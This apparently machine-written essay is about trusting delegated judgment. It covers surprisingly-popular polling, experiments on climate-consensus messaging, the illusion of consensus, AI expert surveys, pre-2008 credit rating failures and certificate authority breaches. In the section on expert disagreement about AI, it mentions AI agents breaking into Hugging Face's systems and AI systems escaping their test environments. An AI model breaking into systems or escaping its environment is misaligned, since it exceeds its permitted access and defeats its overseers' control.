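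One of the questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can guess that many others will get it wrong, whereas people who think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement.

An example with invented numbers shows why the method works. Suppose everyone believes that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it were not. Before thinking about the question, they consider the two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone whose own evidence points to yes should then be 59% confident that Philadelphia is the capital, and someone whose evidence points to no should be 12.5% confident. Their predictions of the yes vote are:

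- people who answer yes: 0.59 × 95% + 0.41 × 65% = 83%
- people who answer no: 0.125 × 95% + 0.875 × 65% = 69%

Philadelphia is not the capital, so 65% of people answer "yes" and 35% answer "no." The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 83% + 0.35 × 69%, or 78%, which leaves 22% for "no." Because "no" gets 13 points more than people predicted, it is the surprisingly popular answer, although it loses the vote by almost two to one.

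The predictions err in this direction because people are unsure which answer is true. Everyone's prediction lies between 65%, the yes vote if the answer is no, and 95%, the yes vote if the answer is yes. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the average prediction must overestimate support for the wrong answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across these topics, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote, which is a useful improvement but still leaves most of the errors.

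The proof assumes that people answer honestly, reason by Bayes' rule and correctly understand how the votes would split if each answer were true. Each answer must also attract more votes when it is true than when it is false. Real people can violate these assumptions. If 5% of people say that the Earth is flat and others predict that only 2% will, the surprisingly popular answer is that the Earth is flat. People with an interest in the result could also cheat by voting for the answer they want and predicting that hardly anyone else will choose it.

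The method also works only if some respondents have relevant evidence. The person running the poll can know nothing about the subject, since the predictions reveal which answer the better-informed people favour. But if no one can tell whether an AI system's answer is right, people will vote the same way whether it is right or wrong. Their predictions will then match the vote, and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

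## Surveys and survey experiments on perceived expert consensus

The poll about Pennsylvania's capital asked people to predict how others would answer. Survey researchers ask the public to make a similar prediction about experts, most often the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The correct answer is at least 97%, but in a 2014 survey only 12% of Americans answered 90% or higher.

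People who can't assess the evidence on climate change may rely on their impression of what scientists think, which they usually get from someone other than the scientists. If that impression is wrong, they can defer to experts and still hold a belief that most experts reject. Psychologists have tested whether correcting the impression also changes the belief.

### The gateway belief model

According to the gateway belief model, a person who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change first raises their estimate of that agreement. They then become more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes lead them to support public action more. Each effect should be smaller than the one before, since a message about what scientists have concluded does not mention policy.

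*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model by surveying 1,104 Americans online. Participants estimated the scientific consensus and gave their own views on scales from 0 to 100, at the start and end of the survey. In between, some saw one of eleven versions of a message about the consensus, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. The messages raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 points compared with a control group.

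The next steps were much smaller. In the fitted model, each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it. The expected effects of the message on these beliefs are therefore:

- climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points
- humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points

Multiplying along every path in the model, including those through worry, gives an increase of only about half a point out of 100 in support for public action.

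*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) reports a repeat of the team's experiment with 6,301 Americans. Half read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening, and the other half sorted words. To disguise the purpose, the researchers also asked about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film, and told participants that the statement was picked at random from a large database.

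Estimates of the consensus rose by 16.8 points among people who read the message and by 0.6 points in the control group. On a seven-point scale, belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 points with the message and 0.07 without it. Support for public action rose by 0.11 points with the message and 0.03 without it.

### Results from other samples

Two later studies checked whether these results hold more widely. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people on six continents, some of whom were shown the 97% message.

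Researchers compare such results by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

| Study | Effect on perceived consensus | Effect on personal belief |
|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues (2019), United States | 0.88 | 0.14 (it is happening), 0.23 (humans cause it) |
| van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 |
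| Većkalov and colleagues (2024), 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06 (it is happening), 0.10 (humans cause it) |

Suppose one person has seen a consensus message and another has not. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means that the first person will give the higher estimate of the consensus about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An effect of 0.12 means that the first person will hold the stronger personal belief about 53% of the time.

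Većkalov and colleagues found that the message had no clear effect on support for public action. Their participants already put the consensus at 85% on average, so they had less to learn than the earlier American samples. They were also unusually well educated, and 68% had university degrees. The number of participants per country ranged from 634 in Germany to nine in Lebanon. The study shows that the message can work outside the United States, but not how well it would work on a typical person in each country.

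The first effect may be larger partly because it is easier to produce. Someone who has just read "97%" can repeat the figure a few minutes later without having thought about the climate. Many participants also had little room to change their beliefs. In the 2019 experiment, about two-thirds already believed that global warming was happening.

A small change in belief may be reasonable. A person who thinks that two-thirds of climate scientists accept a claim already has a good reason to accept it, and learning that the figure is 97% strengthens that reason only somewhat. The participants who changed little may have included both people who already deferred to scientists and people who refused to.

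### Kahan's objections

Dan Kahan doubted that ignorance of the consensus explains much of the disagreement over climate change. In an experiment with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, he showed people a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. Participants were more likely to consider the scientist an expert on climate change when his position suited their cultural values. If people choose their experts this way, a message about what experts think could fail to persuade opponents, or even push them further from the consensus.

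The consensus experiments give little support to the stronger prediction. In 2019 conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, probably in part because their initial estimates were lower (62% versus 76%). Većkalov and colleagues found the same pattern among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found no evidence that the message backfires, though they allowed that some conservatives may resent it.

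Kahan's point about identity still has some support, because conservatives in the 2019 experiment changed their estimates of expert consensus more than liberals did but did not reliably change their own beliefs more. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that accepting a fact about scientists is less threatening than giving up part of one's worldview. This would explain why a message can correct what people think about experts without greatly changing whom they trust.

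A consensus message may also change what people think of the experts. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, studied how such messages affect views of both climate scientists and the climate. For instance, someone who is sure that climate change is a hoax could take near-unanimous agreement as a sign that the scientists are part of the hoax.

Kahan's second objection is about cause and effect. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he reanalysed the 2015 data and reported a comparison missing from the original article: people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The replication answers this objection because, in a much larger sample, the two groups differed on every measure, although the differences were small.

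It is harder to show that the change in perceived consensus caused the change in belief, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the message but not how much each person's estimate rose. Some participants may have raised all their answers to please the researchers, which would make the changes in estimates and beliefs correlate even if neither caused the other. Others may have been persuaded by the message first and then raised their estimate to match their new belief.

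Van der Linden and colleagues reply that their data justify stronger conclusions than an ordinary survey because they analysed changes within each person after random assignment. This rules out permanent differences between people, such as liberals giving higher answers to every question, but not differences in how people react to a message. Disguising the study's purpose should, however, have made it harder for participants to please the researchers. The 27-country experiment can't settle the matter because the researchers did not measure all the beliefs beforehand.

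The evidence is therefore good that consensus messages change beliefs a little, and weaker that they do so in the order the model describes.

### Evidence beyond climate science

Most of this research is about climate change. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found very similar effects for genetically modified food, but too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

Consensus messages do not always work equally well on the two better-studied topics. In an earlier experiment, van Stekelenburg's team first explained what a scientific consensus is and then told people what most scientists think. This corrected misconceptions about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change, according to Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs*. People may accept a correction more easily on a subject that divides political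 parties less.

The level of expert agreement may also affect how well a consensus message persuades people. Većkalov and colleagues showed a third group the 97% message along with a second figure, that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis more than the 97% message alone, possibly because participants already had a fairly accurate idea of the second figure. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, since even a little dissent can weaken a consensus message.

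Sander van der Linden told PsyPost, in *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, that misinformation about the expert consensus undermines support for action, but that it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions it will change along the way. The research did not use representative samples.

### The illusion of consensus

People who hear that 97% of scientists agree do not learn from this how the scientists reached their conclusions. As Goldman argued, agreement is much weaker evidence when the people who agree have all relied on the same source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people take this into account.

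In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about the Japanese economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

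People who read about four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, and people who read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants could pick out the cited experts from a list afterwards, so they had noticed the repetition.

This could be sensible, since an economist chosen by four journalists may be especially good. The researchers therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax policy, and put the same six facts in every optimistic essay. The results were nearly the same, with gains of 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a single repeated source. Readers could still suppose that the students had picked the most convincing source, but this seems a weak reason to be so much more confident.

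In another version, the researchers first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Even among those who chose different sources, confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consensus. But this comparison involved only 79 people, and confidence rose by 20 points with different sources and 14 with a repeated one, so a larger experiment might have found a real difference.

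People were much better at telling independent sources from repeated ones when the articles were about whether a student had seen a bear on a school campus. Several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles about one witness raised it by only 4. Participants apparently understood that repeating a witness's story does not produce another sighting. They found this harder to apply to economic forecasts, where nobody can observe the answer directly.

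Later experiments suggest that the illusion has limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten social media posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After the first few posts, one expert was about as persuasive as several. With more posts, confidence levelled off among people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise among those who saw new ones.

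People also differ in how they treat independent sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) asked 78 Americans to judge 60 real claims and found that most were insensitive to whether sources were independent. Connor Desai and colleagues note that only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement.

Saoirse Connor Desai's team reduced the illusion for some people by explaining how the original sources had used evidence, according to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). In one version, participants read posts that passed on election forecasts from either one polling company or four. People can easily see why four separate polls are better than one, whereas four economists might have used the same data.

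If people judge a claim by how many experts seem to support it, an organised group can mislead them by manufacturing agreement with little effort. Yousif and colleagues mention a study which found that more than 80% of the climate-denial blogs it examined relied on a single self-described polar bear expert who had done no relevant research. Someone who read ten of these blogs might think that ten people had looked into the matter.

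The same can happen without deception when many newspapers repeat one evaluator's finding. People can therefore learn from a consensus message how many experts agree and still misjudge how strong that agreement is as evidence.

### Expert opinion about AI

The consensus messages in these experiments were not about AI, and AI researchers have no consensus comparable to the 97% figure on most questions about AI's risks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

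A journalist could accurately report either that up to half of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe or that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and the two stories would give readers opposite impressions of what experts think. Climate scientists can mostly answer yes or no when asked whether humans are causing climate change, but a question about the future of AI calls for a probability, so a headcount depends on the threshold chosen. Two researchers who answer 9% and 11% nearly agree, but a 10% threshold would put them in different groups.

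The result also depends on whom the researchers count as experts. People who publish on machine learning know how the systems work but may have no special skill at forecasting the systems' effects on society. Many earn their living from AI. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team invited took part, and they may differ from those who didn't.

The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared the views of more than 5,000 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Both surveys took place in 2023 or 2024, so opinions may have changed since more capable models appeared.

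These answers are people's own expectations, not their guesses about what experts expect. The gap could mean that the public misjudges expert opinion, in which case the gateway belief model predicts that correcting the mistake would make people slightly more optimistic. It could also mean that people know what experts think but don't trust them on this subject, perhaps because they suspect a conflict of interest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people both what they expect and what they think experts expect.

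Telling people that experts are divided about AI would probably have a modest effect. Experiments on other scientific topics suggest that hearing about disagreement makes people slightly less favourable to a claim, but does not make its source seem less credible. It is unclear which way this would push opinion on AI, where one side claims the systems are dangerous and the other claims they are manageable.

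### What to rely on when experts disagree

A layperson can first separate what happened from what it implies. Experts who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity can agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. This event is like the bear on the campus, because someone with access to the records can check it. People are fairly good at discounting repeated reports of such events. They are worst at discounting repeated reports of uncertain forecasts, and the largest disputes about AI are about uncertain forecasts.

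A layperson can make some decisions without settling the dispute. Suppose one expert thinks an AI system gives a dangerous drug dose in 1% of cases, and another thinks it does so in 5%. A hospital that would want a pharmacist to check every dose even at 1% can ignore the disagreement. It would need to know who was right only if the check were worthwhile at 5% but not at 1%.

If the decision does depend on who is right, it helps to ask each side for a dated prediction that the other would reject. An expert who expects AI systems to keep escaping their test environments and one who expects developers to solve the problem should predict different numbers of escapes next year. Anyone can check their predictions against the reported incidents, as Goldman's novice can check a predicted eclipse, although companies may not report every incident.

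Until such results are available, a layperson has little basis for choosing the side with more supporters. If the experts whose work seems independent give probabilities from 1% to 20%, treating the risk as uncertain within roughly that range is more accurate than adopting one expert's figure.

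## How credit rating agencies failed before 2008

Before 2008, credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, gave thousands of American mortgage securities AAA, their highest grade. The agencies seemed to agree, so buyers who relied on them saw no expert disagreement to warn them that the ratings were uncertain.

In 2006, Moody's gave a AAA rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them, according to public hearing figures reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. At the time of the hearing, only four American companies had a AAA rating from Moody's. Some of the downgrades were small but many were large, though a downgraded security does not necessarily default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, concluded that the crisis could not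 have happened without the agencies.

### The chain from saver to borrower

A teacher with a pension might have owned part of a mortgage security without knowing it. Her chain of delegated judgment looked roughly like this:

| Party | What it relied on | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Saver | The fund manager | Past returns, but not the risks behind them |
| Fund manager | Ratings from agencies that the rules recognised | The rating and the seller's documents |
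| Regulator who wrote the rules | The agencies' reputation | The agencies' past ratings, mostly of companies |
| Rating agency | A computer model and the bank's description of the loans | The calculations, but usually not the loans |
| Bank that built the security | The lender's data on its borrowers | A sample of the loan files |

The regulator's recognition certified the agencies' competence, since it covered ratings they had not yet given. It also had legal force, because some investors had to use ratings and some rules let banks hold less capital, their cushion against losses, if their bonds had high ratings.

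The banks were best placed to check the loans. They sampled the loans they were buying, and the Commission found that they knew many of the sampled loans met neither the lenders' standards nor the banks' own. They sold securities backed by these loans anyway, and many of the prospectuses did not disclose the problem. Nobody further along the chain could learn about it from the rating.

Anyone could eventually check the ratings against whether borrowers repaid. But this took years, and while house prices were rising, borrowers who could not afford their loans could often sell or refinance instead of defaulting. The ratings therefore built up a good record before they had faced a serious test.

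### How tranching works

A bank can turn risky loans into apparently safe bonds by pooling the loans and selling claims on the pool in ranked layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only after all the others have lost everything.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. A bank puts both in a pool and sells two tranches. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default, and the junior tranche pays $1 only if neither does. If the defaults are independent, the chances that the tranches fail are:

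- senior: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- junior: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The senior tranche is much safer than either bond because the junior tranche has taken on most of the risk. The bank can then do the same thing with the junior tranches. If it pools two of them from separate pairs of bonds, the new senior tranche fails only when both junior tranches do:

0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6%

This tranche is safer than the original bonds, although the bank made it entirely from their riskiest parts. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security built from pools of debts, and a CDO-squared is built from tranches of other CDOs.

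All these figures depend on the correlation between defaults. If the two bonds always default together, the first senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so pooling has not made it any safer than the bonds themselves.

### How small errors grew

Larger pools show how sensitive a CDO-squared can be. In an example that Waldmann quotes in *Find the Mistake*, a bank pools 100 mortgages, each with an independent 5% chance of default. A tranche that fails if ten or more of them default has a 2.8% chance of failing. Suppose the bank makes 100 such tranches from separate pools, combines them, and sells a new tranche that fails if ten or more of the old ones fail. The table shows what happens if the true default rate is 6%:

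| Tranche | Chance of failing if 5% of mortgages default | Chance of failing if 6% default |
|---|---|---|
| Fails if 20 or more mortgages in a pool default | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Fails if 10 or more mortgages in a pool default | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Fails if 10 or more of 100 tranches like the one above fail | 0.05% | 25% |

An error of one percentage point hardly affects the safest tranche of the original pool but makes the repackaged one about 450 times more likely to fail.

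Coval and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic simulation. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 20% within each pool. The bottom tranche of each pool took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the top tranche took the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way. They rated the results by their risk of default, and varied one assumption at a time:

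| Assumption | Top tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default rate, 20% correlation | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default rate | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% default rate | A range | Below the whole scale |
| 40% correlation | A range | B range |
| 60% correlation | BBB range | C |

When the default rate doubled to 10%, the original top tranche lost its AAA rating, but its expected payments fell by only 0.01%. The expected payments of the CDO-squared's middle tranche fell by half.

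In a chain of yes-or-no reports, later links can repeat a mistake or reverse it, but tranching can make a mistake larger. Many real CDOs had the more fragile structure, in which they held other structured securities. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs by value that did so rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. The simulation also assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, but real mortgage pools often contained loans from the same areas and years.

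### Evidence that an agency went beyond its model

The agencies could have made all these errors in good faith by feeding poor estimates into their models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined whether one leading agency's ratings departed from its model. For each of 916 CDOs, they compared the share that the model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

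The agency frequently gave AAA ratings to more of a CDO than its model supported. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's AAA share were upward, and that the average adjustment added about 12 percentage points. For the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the model supported 43% on average, and the agency gave 69%. For those with the largest, about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

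These adjustments made very different CDOs look alike. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz also found that CDOs had very uniform structures, as if banks were designing them to fit the agencies' formulas. Banks could easily do this because the people who designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and often knew what rating to expect before they asked for one.

Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by insurance on the CDO or an experienced manager, either of which could have justified overruling the model. The CDOs that analysts favoured with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had known something that the model left out, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others.

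The draft also reported that only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own default standard for AAA. Most met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

### Why the ratings were too high

The agencies earned most of their income from the issuers whose securities they rated. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue grew from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mainly from rating complex products. An underwriter that disliked an agency's assumptions could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The agencies therefore had a reason to please the issuers they were judging, much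 like the supervisor in Tirole's model.

However, companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings were more reliable. Payment by issuers probably did more damage in structured finance because a few banks brought the agencies many deals. A bank could also redesign a CDO until it got the desired rating, which a company can't easily do with its whole business.

Issuers can also inflate ratings by choosing among honest agencies, a practice called rating shopping. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this in 2009. Suppose a security has a 5% chance of default, and each agency is equally likely to estimate 3%, 5% or 7%. The estimates are right on average, but if the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the lower estimate, the published figure averages 4.1%. With three agencies it averages 3.7%. If the security is more complex and the estimates vary more,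 say 1%, 5% or 9%, the published figure averages 3.2% with only two agencies. This misleads investors only if they don't allow for the unpublished estimates.

In a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, agencies can knowingly inflate ratings, at some risk to their reputations. They are more tempted when many investors take ratings at face value. A second agency can make things worse, because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop for favorable ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found evidence that competition made corporate ratings less reliable. As Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P, ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

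*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. This suggests that shopping doesn't fully explain the inflated ratings. If it did, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because their issuers had no second opinion to hide. The two agencies also disagreed considerably about default correlations and even the quality of the loans, yet they typically gave AAA to the same share of a CDO. An agency raised its ratings above what its own model implied when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

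Investors paid extra for tranches with two ratings, presumably because they took the second as independent confirmation of the first. But a second rating adds little evidence if the agency changed it to match its rival's, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers.

The agencies said they had made honest mistakes. Nicolas Weill of Moody's told the Commission that in early 2007 the company believed the mortgage securities it had rated had enough protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). The president of S&P said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang agreed that direct evidence of misconduct was mainly limited to a few embarrassing emails among more than two million. In one, an analyst said of a deal that "it could be structured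 by cows and we would rate it".

Honest error is plausible because subprime lending, meaning lending to people with poor credit, was new on this scale. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so the agencies had little data on how these mortgages would perform in a downturn. A shared belief that house prices would keep rising could also explain why the errors tended to be optimistic. That belief would affect the figures analysts put into a model, but it does not explain why they then adjusted the model's results, usually upward.

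Ratings could also affect investors who did not believe them. If a rule lets a fund buy only AAA bonds, its manager may choose the AAA bond with the highest yield, even if the yield is high because other investors consider it risky. Coval and colleagues found that senior CDO tranches paid far too little for their risk. Buyers may have trusted the ratings, or they may have accepted a poor price because the rules gave them few other choices.

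Model error probably accounts for much of the loss, since even agencies that followed their models faithfully would have relied on poor data and fragile structures. Competition for fees better explains why an agency so often overruled its model in the issuers' favour. In either case, the rules increased demand for AAA securities.

### Why corporate ratings held up better

Agencies had been rating companies for about a century and could check those ratings against many past defaults, but they had no comparable record for subprime CDOs. Historical data from Fitch put the chance of default within ten years at 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds, 3.74% for BBB and 13.53% for BB.

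A company is also simpler to rate than a CDO, which requires the analyst to estimate how hundreds of debts will behave together. An analyst rating one company does not need to know whether others would fail at the same time, and overestimating that company's strength makes one rating wrong.

Corporate ratings were sometimes badly wrong. S&P still rated Lehman Brothers A in the week before it went bankrupt. But Lehman's failure did not show that most other A ratings were wrong, whereas one mistaken assumption about house prices affected the ratings of thousands of mortgage securities.

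The agencies had earned investors' trust by rating companies, and investors extended that trust to structured products, where the agencies had not earned it. The agencies encouraged this by using the same letter grades for both. By mid-2007, about 60% of structured products had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. A buyer who noticed this difference might have asked whether AAA meant the same thing in both markets.

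### What changed after 2010

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so that a regulator's trust in an agency would no longer bind everyone else. It also created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year and required them to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. The inspections and disclosures addressed a basic weakness, since SEC examinations in 2008 had found that none of the three largest agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, as HousingWire reported.

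The reforms left issuers paying for most ratings. A Senate panel suggested in 2011 that the SEC rank the agencies by accuracy, which would have given investors something close to the track records Goldman wanted. Dodd-Frank had authorised such reforms, but Insurance Journal (2011) warned that they might never happen. The SEC also studied a plan to have an independent body assign agencies to securities, but did not adopt it.

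Dodd-Frank's instruction to federal regulators did not bind the states, which supervise most American insurance. The capital an insurer must hold against a bond still often depends on the bond's rating, which gives insurers a reason to prefer high ratings.

### Ratings of private credit

Private credit is mostly loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system. These loans often have no public market price, and many have private letter ratings, which agencies disclose only to the investor who pays. American life insurers increased their holdings of privately rated debt from $46 billion to $481 billion, or 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a Columbia Business School study described in Institutional Investor.

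*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, found that after regulators proposed a reform of capital charges, the life insurers most affected by it sharply increased their use of private ratings. This supports the view that rules can create demand for generous ratings. It also weakens the case for making investors pay for ratings instead of issuers, since an investor who needs a high rating to hold less capital may not want a strict one.

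Drexler and Polacek estimated that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equivalent to three rating notches, roughly the distance from A to BBB. But a substantial part of that gap comes from the bonds being hard to sell, not from hidden default risk. An agency can correctly judge a borrower's ability to repay even if the loan would be hard to sell in a crisis.

The Columbia researchers were more critical, concluding that private ratings systematically understate credit risk and that life insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year. Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) noted that nobody had yet peer-reviewed the study. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, questioned the study's methods in *Private Credit*, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

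An earlier review by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for state regulators, covered 109 securities that its own staff had rated. Private agencies later rated them three notches higher on average. The Royal Gazette reported that the NAIC retracted the review after the industry objected. KBRA said Fitch then used the retracted data to criticise smaller agencies, and accused Fitch of trying to win their business.

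The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings. In 2024, about a quarter of the investments of insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings, according to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025). The danger is probably smaller in most other countries. Supervisors in most jurisdictions estimated that private credit made up less than 5% of insurers' total assets, though definitions vary and the data are incomplete, according to *GIMAR 2025 Section 3.2* (2025), a report by the IAIS, the supervisors' international association.

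Insurers' private ratings get some outside scrutiny. The NAIC has had the authority to challenge them since January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. When S&P rates an insurer, it can also replace another agency's rating of a bond with its own assessment, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). S&P competes with some of the agencies it checks, so it has a reason to look for their mistakes, and perhaps also to exaggerate them.

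## How certificate authorities failed and what was changed

A web certificate is supposed to show that the server answering a browser belongs to the site named in the address bar. Without one, a criminal on a bank customer's network could pose as the bank and read whatever the customer typed. A false certificate is wrong from the day someone issues it, and outsiders can often prove it, whereas investors may wait years to learn that a credit rating was too generous.

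Certificate authorities, the companies and public bodies that issue the certificates, have failed repeatedly since 2011. Browser makers punished the authorities and changed the chain itself, so these failures show which repairs help a chain of delegated judgment.

### What a browser checks

Every secure site has a private key and a public key, which are very large numbers. The site's operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. Authorities sign certificates in the same way. When someone opens a secure site, the browser takes a fraction of a second to go through these steps:

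1. The site sends its certificate, which contains its domain name, its public key, an expiry date and the signature of an intermediate authority.
2. The browser checks the name and date, and makes sure that the site holds the matching private key.
3. The site also sends the intermediate authority's certificate. The browser uses the public key in it to check the signature on the site's certificate.
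4. The intermediate authority's certificate has the signature of a root authority, which the browser checks in turn. Some chains have several intermediates.
5. The browser looks for the root in its root store, a list of roots that the browser's maker accepts. If the root is missing, the user sees a warning.

A root authority signs its own certificate, so the signature is no reason to trust it. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft decide which roots their products accept, according to *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a guide by the hosting company ITLDC. These companies require authorities to follow rules from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers. Each authority pays auditors to report every year on whether it has followed the rules, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies.

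A bank's customer therefore relies on a browser maker, an auditor, a root authority and an intermediate, and has probably heard only of the browser maker. The chain does rest on a direct check, because an authority must confirm that an applicant controls the domain before issuing a certificate. For example, it can ask the applicant to put a random code on the site and then look for the code.

### Why one bad root is enough

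Unless a certificate authority is technically restricted, it can issue a certificate for almost any domain, and browsers will accept it. A bank is therefore at risk from the most careless authority, even if it chooses a very careful one for its own certificates.

Consulting more independent judges makes a verdict more reliable if people follow the majority. Adding roots does the opposite, because a browser needs only one of them to approve a site. Suppose that a browser accepts 100 roots and that each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails in a year is:

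1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

Over ten years, the chance is 63%. The system here is much weaker than any single root, although people often describe such a system as only as strong as its weakest root. One unusually bad root also makes a large difference. If 99 roots each have a 0.1% chance of failure and the last has a 5% chance, the yearly risk rises to 14%.

If browsers required certificates from two separate authorities, a forger would need both to fail. The chance of two or more failures among the 100 roots in the same year is about 0.5%. But every site would have to deal with two authorities, and would stop working if either made a mistake. Browser makers have instead tried to make failures rarer, smaller and easier to notice.

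### A breach that the authority kept secret

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued certificates for the government's online services and had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011, intruders used its systems to create 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Investigators found traces of the attack from 17 June. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July but did not tell the public.

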